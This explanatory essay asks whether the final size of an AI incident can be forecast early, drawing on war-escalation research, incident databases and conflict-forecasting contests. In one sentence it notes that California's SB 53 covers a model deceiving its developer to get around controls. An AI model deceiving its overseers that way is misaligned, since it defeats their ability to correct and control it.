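# Forecasting the final size of an AI incident from its early phase: what the study of war escalation does and does not show

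## What it means to forecast the size of an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. Examples include a chatbot that gives thousands of customers wrong advice, a fraud that uses a cloned voice, and a driverless bus that hits a wall. Some incidents end within minutes and affect one person, while others go on for years. Forecasting the final size of an incident means estimating, while it is still going on, how much harm it will have done by the end.

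Research on war gives a reason to doubt that such forecasts can be precise. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found that large wars mostly became large because fighting intensified along the way. They also found that, except in very large civil wars, fighting was about as likely to grow tenfold from one year to the next as to shrink tenfold. When they simulated future civil wars in four populous countries, most outcomes ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000 deaths. (These figures come from the preprint; the final version, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Science Advances* on August 5, 2026.) Nobody has yet published the same measurement for AI incidents, and there is reason to expect a different result, because a developer can often switch off a faulty model, whereas a war has at least two sides that choose to keep fighting.

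### What counts as an incident, and as its size

Organisations disagree about whether a near miss counts as an AI incident. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses "AI incident" only for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm. Its list of harms covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, includes near harms as well as actual ones.

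*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions and shows that those in law tend to be narrower. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents", such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, also deals mostly with severe harm, but it includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is harmed. The OECD's definition is the practical one for questions of size, because a near miss adds nothing to a total of harm.

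The size of an incident is the amount of harm or spread it has caused so far, in a stated unit. Its final size is the total once it has ended. The choice of unit matters. Suppose an electricity supplier updates its customer chatbot, and the new version tells people their bill is due a week later than it is. Over three days, the chatbot sends 1.1 million wrong messages to 400,000 customers. Most still pay on time out of habit, and the late fees come to $90,000.

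Whether the invented chatbot error is a large incident depends on what is measured. In a real incident, which the AI Incident Database listed on its front page in mid-November 2026, a romance-scam ring in Taiwan allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million, about US$28 million. The chatbot error affected about twenty times as many people as the scam, but the scam's losses were about three hundred times larger. The chatbot error also involved only one system, the fewest possible, yet it produced a huge number of harmful outputs.

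No single unit is right for every purpose. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on large AI models, used two: death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version dropped those thresholds and adopted California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues recount.

The size of an incident also depends on which date counts as its end. The European Commission's reporting template has a field for the end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Final size has to include all harm up to the day it stops. In the invented case, the supplier might correct the chatbot on Thursday but continue charging late fees for another fortnight, and those fees would count.

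It is just as unclear whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. In November 2026 the Medical Chamber of Slovenia warned of an AI-altered video in which a surgeon seems to promote a supposed parasite remedy, and called it a repeated misuse of the same doctor's identity. The same harm could be recorded as several small incidents or one larger one, depending on whether the videos are counted separately or grouped.

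### Number, size and attention

The best-known figures on AI incidents are counts. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. Most of that gap arises because human editors check each entry in the database, while the OECD's monitor gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages.

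Editorial work also affects the count. Atherton (2026), who writes the database's regular round-ups, notes that the lag between an event and its entry varies widely, and that entries can be added in clusters when editors work through older material. The 148 entries added from May to July 2026 included a batch of reporting from Kosovo.

Even a perfect count of incidents would not measure their size, because it gives every incident the same weight. The Taiwanese scam is one entry, and so is the collision of a self-driving bus with a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on November 9, 2026, which injured nobody. One year could easily have twice as many incidents as another but less harm.

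Media attention is a different measure of an incident's size. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorted 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. The average incident had 4.87 reports, 29.8% had only one, and the most heavily covered had 151. The real spread may be wider, because the method tends to split single incidents into several groups. It produced 476 groups from a test set of 351 known incidents. The trend in attention also depends on how it is measured. According to the OECD, media coverage of AI incidents seems to have increased recently but has fallen as a share of all AI news.

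Coverage and harm don't necessarily increase together or at the same time. The city of Toyooka announced its bus accident on the day it happened. The Taiwanese ring began its work in 2022, but prosecutors announced the indictments in September 2026, so much of the harm probably built up before the wider public heard of it. An early forecast estimates the harm of one incident, and the number of articles is a poor measure of that harm, especially because reports are often counted well after it occurs.

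### How a total builds up

Clauset and colleagues describe a war by its deaths in the first year and a series of ratios they call escalation factors. Each factor is the size added in one period divided by the size added in the period before. A factor above 1 is escalation and a factor below 1 is deescalation. The same arithmetic works for an AI incident measured by the hour. An incident that causes 100 harms in its first hour, then 200, 200 and 50 in the next three, has escalation factors of 2, 1 and 0.25.

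| Hour | Harms in that hour | Escalation factor | Harms so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 500 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.25 | 550 |

If the incident ends there, its final size is 550. The same total follows from the first hour and the factors alone:

100 × (1 + 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 × 0.25) = 550

Each factor changes the number of harms in every later hour, so the early factors affect the total most. If the same three factors came in reverse order, there would be 100, 25, 25 and 50 harms in the four hours, a total of only 200.

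The factors depend on the length of the period. In two-hour blocks, the series above becomes 300 and 250, which gives a single factor of about 0.83 and hides the early doubling. An hour with no harm also causes a problem, because calculating the next factor would mean dividing by zero. Clauset and colleagues avoid this by including only years with at least 25 battle deaths. Repeating their measurement on AI incidents would require a similar minimum.

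An event can become large by starting large, lasting long or intensifying. Any of these could lead to a final size of about 10,000 harms. A faulty update that goes out to all users at once could cause them all in its first hour. A scoring system with a small, steady fault could cause 10 harms an hour for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. An error that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) pass on to one another could cause 10 harms in the first hour and twice as many in each hour that follows, which adds up to 10,230 after ten hours. After one hour, the steady fault and the spreading error would look the same, with 10 harms each. Real incidents can combine these patterns, for instance by starting large and then lasting a long time.

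How long an incident lasts depends on its stopping rate, which is the probability that an incident or war still in progress ends in the next period. At a constant stopping rate of 20% an hour, incidents last five hours on average, but about 11% are still running after ten hours. The rate can also change over time. Clauset and colleagues estimate that in civil wars it falls steeply over the first few years, so a war that has already lasted a long time will probably continue. AI incidents might instead have a stopping rate that jumps once somebody notices the fault.

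### Forecast ranges and heavy tails

A forecast range is an interval that should contain the final size with a stated probability. If that probability is 90%, about ninety out of a hundred such ranges should contain the true figure. For quantities that grow by multiplication, the ratio of the upper end to the lower end is the best measure of how informative the range is.

By the end of its third hour, the incident in the table has caused 500 harms, 200 of them in the latest hour. If each later escalation factor could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, the fourth hour would add between 20 and 2,000 harms, and the fifth between 2 and 20,000. If the factors stayed between 0.8 and 1.25, the fifth hour would add between 128 and about 313. So whether the war finding applies to AI incidents depends largely on how much their escalation factors vary and how soon the incidents stop.

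A distribution of sizes has a heavy tail when a few very large events make up much of the total. Wars between states are a standard example. The median interstate war since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million, more than 2,000 times as many. When a distribution has a heavy tail, the average of past events predicts the size of the next one poorly, and a forecaster cannot dismiss the upper end of the range as a remote possibility. Zhang and colleagues found a heavy tail in news coverage of AI incidents, but coverage measures attention, and harm might follow a different pattern.

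A forecaster also has to state what response the forecast assumes. Suppose a forecast of 50,000 harms leads a developer to withdraw a model, and the count then stops at 600. The forecast may still have been correct about what would have happened if nobody had acted.

### Who needs an early forecast

The developer usually has to decide first, often whether to roll back to the previous version of the system. A developer who forecasts too low leaves the fault running while harm accumulates. Forecasting too high means taking a working service away from people who rely on it, and after a few false alarms staff may take the next warning less seriously.

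A wide range can be enough for the developer to decide whether to roll back. Suppose that a rollback costs $200,000 in lost service and would prevent all further harm, and that each further harm costs $100. The rollback then breaks even at 2,000 further harms. A forecast of 3,000 to 300,000 further harms justifies the rollback despite its width, because the whole range is above 2,000. A much narrower forecast of 1,000 to 4,000 leaves the decision open because the break-even point falls inside it.

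Heavy tails make the choice harder. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 100 further harms and a 10% chance of 50,000. The most likely outcome is far below the break-even point, but the average is 5,090 harms, or $509,000. A developer who wants to keep expected costs down should roll back, even though the rollback will seem unnecessary in nine cases out of ten.

Regulators depend on companies' reports, and the first ones come early. Under the EU's AI Act, a company has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues note that the number of users harmed may be hard to assess at that stage. A regulator who underestimates the incident may send investigators too late and fail to warn other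 firms that use the same model. Overestimating it ties up scarce staff and may lead the regulator to suspend a system when doing so causes harm.

An insurer has to set money aside for claims that have not come in yet. If the forecast is too low, the reserve runs short, and where many clients use the same model, the shortfalls happen at the same time. If it is too high, the insurer ties up capital and has to charge more, perhaps so much that some customers go without cover. A developer may only need to know whether the harm will pass the break-even point, but a wide forecast range is costly for an insurer that has to pay for each additional harm, even when both ends of the range call for the same action.

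## How wars reach their final size

In the 1940s Lewis Fry Richardson argued that the heavy tail in the sizes of wars follows a power law, a pattern now called Richardson's law. The probability of a war with x deaths is then proportional to x^(−α), where the exponent α determines how quickly larger wars become rarer.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested the power law on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that an exponent of 1.53 fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. With that exponent, about 30 of every 100 wars that pass 10,000 deaths also pass 100,000, and about 9 pass a million. Human height varies far less. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million people would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

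War sizes have such a heavy tail that it is hard to tell whether the risk of large wars is falling. Nineteen wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began between 1823 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. Yet when Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% of them contained a stretch at least that long and that peaceful. He estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another century before it was clearly more than luck. If the harm from AI incidents has a similar tail, a few years without a very large incident would also be weak evidence that the risk had fallen.

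The law doesn't fit wars with fewer than about 7,000 deaths, and civil wars are generally smaller, with relatively few very large ones. It also describes final sizes without explaining them. Cederman (2003), in *Modeling the Size of Wars*, called it "a regularity in search of a theory" and proposed an explanation based on self-organized criticality, in which a system can build up to a state where a small disturbance may set off a chain reaction of almost any size, as one more grain can on a pile of sand. His simulation of states and wars produced power laws. He later worked with Aaron Clauset, Barbara Walter and Kristian Gleditsch on the study of escalation, which looks at how deaths build up within each war.

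### Yearly deaths since 1946

In a March 2025 preprint, Clauset and colleagues used a dataset of annual battle deaths from 1946 to 2008, published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The dataset counts soldiers and civilians killed in combat in armed disputes over government or territory, and includes a dispute only in years when it caused at least 25 battle deaths.

The study includes 299 civil wars, some with foreign involvement, and 22 interstate wars. The civil wars cover 1,714 conflict-years (one conflict in one calendar year), and the interstate wars cover 119. If fighting stopped for one year and then resumed, Clauset and colleagues counted it as the same war, but after a longer gap they counted a new one.

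Duration alone doesn't explain why some of these wars became so large. By 2008, the conflict between the Ethiopian government and the Oromo Liberation Front had lasted 25 years and caused an estimated 650 deaths. The Chinese civil war caused more than a million deaths in the four years from 1946 to 1949. When Clauset and colleagues pooled all the wars, differences in duration accounted for only 15% of the variation in size on a logarithmic scale.

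The conclusion that large wars are not unusually long is a little too strong, given the figures reported with it. Duration accounts for 30% of the variation in size among civil wars and 45% among interstate wars. The largest civil wars tend to be long, and very large interstate wars are seldom short. A long war can stay small, but the fighting can intensify in each further year that it lasts.

Wars don't usually start large. The typical civil war in the data caused about 315 deaths in its first year (a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of extreme cases). First-year deaths had almost no correlation with the country's population.

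### How much fighting changes from year to year

Clauset and colleagues calculated 1,415 yearly escalation factors from the 188 civil wars that lasted more than a year, and 97 from 18 interstate wars. In the civil wars, 44% of the factors were exactly 1, which would mean that the number of deaths did not change.

The number of deaths per year can change greatly during a war. In Guatemala's civil war, which lasted from 1963 to 1995, about 2,000 people died in most years, but the number rose to 10,000 in the early 1980s before returning to its earlier level. In Afghanistan, deaths fell from around 30,000 a year to around 5,000 after Soviet troops withdrew.

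Apart from the factors of exactly 1, rises and falls of the same proportion were about equally common, even hundredfold ones. Both tails of the distribution follow a power law with an exponent of about 2.1, so a rise beyond a given factor becomes about 13 times less likely when that factor is ten times larger. This decline is slow enough to leave room for extreme changes. Clauset and colleagues estimate a risk of about 10% that deaths will at least roughly double in a further year, and about 1% that they will rise tenfold or more.

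These risks accumulate in a long war. If each year's change were independent of the others, a war that continued for ten more years would have about a 65% chance of at least one doubling and a 10% chance of at least one tenfold rise. A tenfold rise also changes the number of deaths more than an equally likely tenfold fall. In a war with 1,000 deaths a year, the rise would mean 9,000 more deaths the next year, while the fall would mean 900 fewer.

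The symmetry applies only to wars that continue. A war that ends, or falls below 25 deaths for good, produces no further escalation factor, because the study accounts for endings separately, through the war's duration. A war in progress is therefore more likely to subside or end than to escalate. Switching off a faulty AI system would likewise end an incident without producing a low escalation factor.

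### How reliable the factors are

Many of the escalation factors of exactly 1 come from how researchers compiled the data. Gohdes and Price (2013), in *First Things First*, examined the PRIO dataset and found that 35.4% of its yearly entries were a total for several years, divided evenly among them. For Cambodia from 1980 to 1986, for example, the only estimate was 48,800 deaths for the whole period. Dividing by seven gives about 6,970 deaths in every year and six escalation factors of exactly 1, however the deaths were actually spread across the years. For another 18.3% of entries, the compilers adjusted an average using partial information, such as yearly losses on the government side. Only the remaining 46.3% had their own yearly figure.

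Clauset and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the even division but see no reason why correcting it would change the tails of the distribution. That is plausible for the averaged totals, which mostly hide changes. But missing estimates could create false changes. Gohdes and Price found that 39.4% of entries had no best estimate, only a low and a high figure taken from a broad category (25 to 999 deaths, or 1,000 to 9,999).

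In those cases Clauset and colleagues used the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which is about 158 deaths for the lower category and 3,162 for the upper one. If a war had no better figures, a rise from 900 deaths to 1,100 would appear as a twentyfold escalation, while a rise from 30 to 900 would not appear at all.

Even the death toll for a single year can be very uncertain. For the Gulf War in 1991, the dataset has a best estimate of 28,245 deaths, a low estimate of 1,545 and a high estimate of 43,245. The high estimate is 28 times the low one, a wider gap than most of the changes the study measures.

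In *The Waning of War is Real*, Lacina and Gleditsch (2013) replied to the criticism of the dataset they had created, arguing that errors could explain the long-term decline in battle deaths only under very strong assumptions. But that dispute was about a trend over decades, and errors that cancel out over sixty years can still distort the ratio between one year's deaths and the next's.

So the exponent of 2.1 is less certain than its stated margin of 0.1 suggests. Recalculating the factors using only entries with their own yearly figures would check this directly, but the preprint doesn't do so. Repeating the measurement for AI incidents will be similarly difficult if companies report one total for a whole incident, because dividing that total evenly over the incident's hours would hide all escalation.

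### Building a war from its parts

To find out whether escalation could explain the final sizes of civil wars, Clauset and colleagues built a simple simulation. It has no adjustable settings. Every number comes from the historical data, in four steps:

1. Draw a duration at random from the durations of real civil wars.
2. Draw the number of deaths in the first year from the first-year figures of real civil wars.
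3. For each further year, draw a real escalation factor and multiply the current year's deaths by it.
4. Add up the deaths in all years to get the final size.

The draw in the third step depends on the current intensity of the fighting. Clauset and colleagues sorted the historical factors into four groups by the number of deaths in the year before the change: 100 or fewer, 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000, and more than 10,000. A simulated war with 600 deaths in the current year gets a factor from a real war in the second group.

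Suppose the simulation draws a duration of five years and 300 deaths in the first year, followed by factors of 2, 1, 5 and 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

| Year | Group for the draw (deaths in the year before) | Factor | Deaths in that year | Deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 2 | 600 | 900 |
| 3 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 100 to 1,000 | 5 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
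| 5 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.3 | 900 | 5,400 |

The war's final size is 5,400 deaths, more than half of them in the fourth year. If the factor for that year had been 0.2 instead of 5, and the last factor had stayed the same, the total would have been 1,656.

For comparison, Clauset and colleagues ran a version without escalation, which multiplies first-year deaths by the war's length in years. For the invented war, that gives 300 × 5 = 1,500 deaths. They then compared 50 simulated sets of wars from each version with the historical record.

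The simulation with escalation closely matched the whole range of civil war sizes and how size increases with duration. The simulation without it produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths, and its wars were generally too small for how long they lasted. It produced about the right number of very large wars, but Clauset and colleagues consider that match misleading. Large civil wars tend to subside, but the simulation can't reproduce this without escalation factors, so a war that starts with intense fighting stays intense until it ends.

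The preprint describes this failure inconsistently. Its discussion cites the comparison as evidence that a model without escalation can't reproduce the largest civil wars, but according to its results, the model produces too few wars in the middle of the range. The results are more detailed, and they support the narrower conclusion that escalation is needed to explain why so many civil wars reach thousands or tens of thousands of deaths.

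The close match also does not test prediction, because the simulation draws on the same wars whose sizes it reproduces. A simulated war may combine the duration of one real conflict, the first year of another and escalation factors from several more. If some wars had a lasting tendency to escalate year after year, this shuffling would break up those runs, and the simulated sizes should look different from the real ones. They look much the same, which suggests that a war's earlier history adds little information beyond its current level of fighting, at least for reproducing the overall range of sizes.

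### Why large civil wars tend to subside

Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths in a year tended to have fewer the next year, and this tendency grew steadily stronger with the number of deaths. Wars below that level tended to escalate. The effect is small compared with the variation between wars, so it would be hard to see in any single conflict.

The rise at the lower end comes mostly from the 25-death minimum. If a war with 40 deaths in one year still qualifies the next year, its escalation factor can't be lower than 25 ÷ 40, or about 0.63, but it can be as high as 100. Leaving out the larger falls raises the average. No such limit applies at the upper end, so Clauset and colleagues treat the decline there as a real feature of civil wars.

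Several factors may limit the size of a civil war. The war takes place within one country, whose population limits how many people can fight and die. Rebels also usually have less capacity than a state to find money, weapons and recruits. War fatigue, bargaining and international pressure may also play a part.

Population size can't explain much of a tendency that starts at 500 deaths a year, which is one death for every 100,000 people in a country of 50 million. A shortage of people might matter in the most extreme cases, such as the Greek civil war of 1946 to 1949, which killed 154,000 in a country of 7.4 million. At lower levels, the limited capacity of rebels is a more likely explanation. For AI incidents, the number of potential victims may become a limit sooner, because a fault in a product with 10,000 users could affect all of them in a day.

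Clauset and colleagues also suggest ways to test the idea about capacity. If it is correct, civil wars should have more potential to escalate when the rebels can act much like a state, as in China and the United States, or when foreign governments support them, as the United States did in Afghanistan. The preprint doesn't report either comparison, so these explanations remain hypotheses.

Measurement error could also explain part of the decline. An unusually high count is more likely than an average one to be an overestimate, so the next year's count will tend to be lower even if the fighting hasn't changed. Gohdes and Price also note that documenting violence is dangerous, so reported deaths may fall just as the fighting gets worse. Interstate wars in the same dataset don't show the decline, which counts against a purely statistical explanation, but there are too few of them for this to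 be conclusive.

### A borrowed model for wars between states

Interstate wars with more than 500 deaths a year were about as likely to escalate as to subside. Clauset and colleagues argue that this is because states can keep raising money through taxes and soldiers through conscription, and because alliances can draw in more countries, as happened in 1914.

The evidence is thin, because 22 wars produced only 97 escalation factors. Clauset and colleagues left out the factors of exactly 1 and found no statistically significant difference between interstate and civil wars, but a test with so few cases could easily miss a moderate difference.

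There were too few interstate wars to build a separate simulation from their yearly deaths, so Clauset and colleagues adapted the civil war simulation and compared the results with the 95 interstate wars since 1823. They took durations from those 95 wars, which were usually shorter than civil wars. For first-year deaths, they multiplied the civil war figures by 20 to reflect the larger scale of wars between states. They drew every escalation factor from the full set of civil war factors, whatever the current level of fighting, so that large simulated wars had no tendency to subside.

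They tried six versions in all:

| Version | Difference from the basic design | Match with real interstate wars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No escalation; first-year deaths taken from wars that lasted one year | Too few large wars |
| 2 | None: one escalation factor a year | Moderate; slightly too few of the largest wars |
| 3 | Two factors a year, multiplied together | Close |
| 4 | Durations taken from civil wars | Wars too large |
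| 5 | Three factors a year | About as good as version 3 |
| 6 | Factors drawn from a smooth curve with an exponent of 2, without the excess of 1s | About as good as version 3 |

Version 3 represents the idea that interstate wars escalate faster than civil wars. The preprint's main text describes it as two separate draws, but the appendix describes it as a single draw multiplied by itself. Squaring a single draw would produce wider swings, because two separate draws can partly cancel each other out.

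The comparison supports escalation in general more than any particular version of it. Versions 3, 5 and 6 fit about equally well, although they make different assumptions about how quickly fighting changes. The multiplier of 20 is also an assumption, because the data on the 95 wars don't include the yearly deaths needed to measure first-year sizes. A simulation with these choices can show that escalation can produce Richardson's law, but not that real wars followed the same process.

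Clauset and colleagues changed their wording accordingly. In the preprint, they call escalation both necessary and sufficient to explain how large wars become large. In the final version's abstract, they call it the "primary mechanism" behind large wars but only a "plausible mechanism" for Richardson's law. The final wording fits the interstate evidence better.

### What yearly battle deaths leave out

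Calendar years are a crude unit for measuring escalation. If a war starts in October and kills 100 people every month, it will kill 300 in its first calendar year and 1,200 in its second. The escalation factor would be 4, although the monthly death rate had not changed. This may be one reason why the first factor in a civil war averaged 1.25 in the data while the second averaged 0.85.

*A scaling theory of armed conflict avalanches* (2020) uses finer data, on individual battles in Africa. It groups battles into one chain if they took place within 128 days and 140 km of each other. The deaths, durations and geographical extent of these chains all have power-law tails, so extreme differences in size don't come only from counting by year. But the study doesn't measure escalation factors, and it remains unknown whether fighting varies as much from month to month as Clauset and colleagues found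 it does from year to year.

Battle deaths are also only part of the harm a war does. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) maintains a similar series that starts in 1989 and excludes deaths from disease, starvation, crime and attacks aimed only at civilians. Those excluded deaths may peak later than the fighting or continue after it ends, so battle deaths can fall while a war's total harm is still growing quickly.

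The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't model why fighting escalates. According to some theories of war, fighting should usually calm down over time, because each side learns how strong the other is and has less reason to continue. The symmetry of the escalation factors doesn't fit that prediction well. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a lack of trust may be more important, since two sides may agree about who is stronger and still keep fighting because neither believes the other would honour a settlement.

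The simulation draws each escalation factor at random, but escalation itself need not be random. Generals and governments may know that an offensive is coming or that an ally is about to withdraw. Clauset and colleagues suggest that future models include the type of dispute, the geography and the strength of each side and its allies. Each of these could help a forecaster anticipate some of what now looks random. The developer of a faulty AI system may also have advance knowledge, for example that an update has reached only a tenth of its users and will reach the rest overnight.

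## How well the size of an ongoing war can be forecast

Clauset and colleagues write in their preprint's abstract that escalation drives "enormous uncertainty" in forecasts of how large a civil war will become. They left that sentence out of the final version's abstract. The claim comes from two exercises in the preprint that use the simulation built from historical wars, one on civil wars that might start in the future and the other on wars that were ongoing in 2008.

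### Imagined wars in four countries

In the first exercise, Clauset and colleagues imagined a civil war starting in 2025 or 2060 in the United States, China, India or Nigeria. They set the number of first-year deaths by taking the share of the population killed in the first year of a randomly chosen real civil war and multiplying it by the projected population of the country in the scenario. For example, Turkey's war with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) caused 442 deaths in 1984 in a population of 47.6 million, or about 9 per million. The same share of a population of 340 million would be about 3,200 deaths.

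The most common outcome was around 50,000 deaths in China and India and around 10,000 in the United States and Nigeria.

Much of the wide range of outcomes that Clauset and colleagues attribute to escalation, mostly from 1,000 to 1,000,000 deaths, comes from differences in first-year deaths. The first-year death rates they drew from vary from about one death per 100 million people to one per 100. Under the curve they fitted to those rates, the upper end of a 90% forecast range for first-year deaths would be about 3,000 times the lower end, before any escalation. Someone forecasting a war in progress already has an estimate of its first-year deaths, so the thousandfold range of outcomes is a poor guide to how uncertain that forecast would be.

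Scaling by population also raises the forecasts. The typical share is about 19 deaths per million people, or more than 26,000 deaths in the first year in a country of 1.4 billion. Civil wars have typically killed about 315 people in their first year, whatever the country's size. The largest civil wars did tend to happen in the largest countries, which gives the upper end of the forecasts some basis in history, but the smallest civil wars also tended to happen in those countries.

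### Three wars in progress

The second exercise is closer to forecasting an AI incident from its early phase. Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars in Turkey, Ethiopia and Myanmar, starting each simulation from the number of deaths in 2008 and drawing escalation factors for later years.

They also needed a rule for when each war would stop. From 264 finished civil wars, they estimated a rate of 0.57 for the first four years of a war and 0.09 from the fifth year on. In their formula, these rates give a war about a 43% chance of stopping in each of the first four years and about a 9% chance in each later year. All three wars had already lasted more than four years, so the lower rate applied throughout. At that rate, a war has about a 40% chance of continuing for at least ten more years.

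Such long remaining durations make the forecasts much wider. The fitted curve for escalation factors implies that, if a war continues for another year, there is a 90% chance that its deaths in that year will be between a fifth of this year's number and five times as many. If the factors were independent, the 90% range for the tenth year would be from less than a hundredth of this year's number to more than a hundred times as many. Large civil wars tend to subside, which would narrow this range somewhat. Clauset and colleagues describe the simulated final sizes of the three wars as broadly distributed, but don't state a range for any of them.

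### Spread and error

These ranges show how much a model's results vary when it draws escalation factors at random, not how wrong forecasts of real wars have been. A forecaster who knows about a coming ceasefire could do much better than the simulation, but the simulated ranges could also be too narrow if future wars behave in ways that past ones did not.

We can judge how well a war's final size can be forecast only by comparing many forecasts with outcomes. Good forecasts are calibrated, so events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. They should also be sharp, which means they concentrate the probability on few outcomes. A range from 25 deaths to 100 million would almost always contain a civil war's final size, but it is too wide to be useful.

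Although the preprint appeared in 2025, Clauset and colleagues don't compare their three forecasts from 2008 with the roughly sixteen years of fighting that followed. Such a comparison would have to follow the same dispute in each country. The war in Tigray, for example, began in 2020 and was extremely deadly, so adding its deaths to an older Ethiopian conflict could make a forecast look better or worse than it was. Even with a careful comparison, three wars would be too few to show whether the forecast ranges were calibrated.

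### A forecasting contest with scores

The best evidence on forecast error comes from a contest run by the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of PRIO and Uppsala University. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries, which forecast the number of deaths each month in conflicts involving a state, as counted by UCDP (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*). Some entries covered whole countries, and others covered squares about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East.

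The teams had to give probabilities for different numbers of deaths. They made test forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data only up to the previous October. They also made real forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. They submitted the real forecasts by the end of June 2024, and the organisers stored them until the outcomes were known, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024).

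The main score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and y is the actual number, then:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

The term 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at least y, and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. Hegre and colleagues give the example of a forecast with a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. If nobody dies, it scores 101 × 0.1², or about 1. If 101 people die, it scores 101 × 0.9², or about 82. A more cautious forecast, with equal chances of 0 and 120 deaths, scores 30 in both cases. A confident forecast therefore scores better than a cautious one if it is right, but much worse if it is wrong.

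The organisers compared the entries with several very simple forecasts, or baselines. One always predicts zero deaths. Another assumes that the latest month's level of fighting will continue, with a little random variation. A third treats each of the past 12 months in the same country as equally likely to be repeated, and a fourth draws on the past 20 years in all countries. Their scores for whole countries were:

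| Year | Always zero | Latest month | Past 12 months | All countries, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 | 23.6 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 22.5 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 | 86.6 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 | 120.3 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Average | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 | 56.2 |

If the forecast is zero, the error equals the number of deaths, so the first column also shows the average number of deaths per country per month. Over the six years, the past-12-months baseline reduced that error by only 13%, but the reduction varied widely from year to year. In 2019, when recent fighting was a good guide, the baseline cut the error by 60%. In 2022, it did slightly worse than a forecast of no deaths.

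A forecast can fail badly when fighting subsides, as happened in 2023. The latest-month baseline had an error of 679 deaths per country per month that year, while the actual average was 53.5. An error that large can only come from predicting far too many deaths. Hegre and colleagues say that this baseline failed to anticipate new wars from 2021 to 2023, but the main problem in 2023 must have been that the very intense fighting of October 2022 did not last.

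### How the entries did

Some entries beat the baselines on past data. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, first estimated whether anyone would die in a given square and month, and then how many. With few exceptions, their models beat the baselines on all three of the contest's scores, but only by small margins. Fewer than 0.4% of the squares had any deaths in an average month, so each score mostly reflects places where no one died. When they looked only at countries and years with violence, their models were clearly better than the baselines.

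The real forecasts were less encouraging. In February 2025, PRIO reported that the past-12-months baseline, which the organisers call Conflictology, was leading the rankings for both countries and squares. A model that treats conflicts as moving between observed states was close behind at the country level. In an earlier VIEWS contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most entries scored worse than a forecast of no change.

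So it is hard to do much better than assuming the coming year will resemble the last one. But the interim ranking covered only part of one year, and the table shows how much scores can change from year to year. The 2018 to 2023 tests cover more time, but teams designed their models after most of those years had passed, which made it easier to choose a method that happened to suit those years.

The contest also covered outbreaks in previously peaceful places, which forecasters of an ongoing war don't have to predict. Hegre and colleagues note that even sophisticated models tend to miss these outbreaks. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, PRIO reports that models did particularly well if they captured how violence recurs over time and clusters in space, even with few other inputs. Forecasting should therefore be easier where fighting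 has already started, though the largest errors in predicted deaths will also tend to occur there.

Identifying the deadliest wars is easier than forecasting their size. PRIO says VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. But the central VIEWS forecast for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month, to 4,300 deaths. That was still well below the roughly 7,200 deaths UCDP had by then recorded there for 2025.

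None of these forecasts predicts a war's final size. Forecasts in the VIEWS contest cover 3 to 14 months ahead, while many civil wars last for years. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests a different model over six-month periods, on the grounds that a year is probably too far ahead for reliable predictions of this kind. Forecasting final size also requires estimating how long the war will last, and the VIEWS scores don't measure errors in that estimate.

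### Whether fighting returns to its usual level

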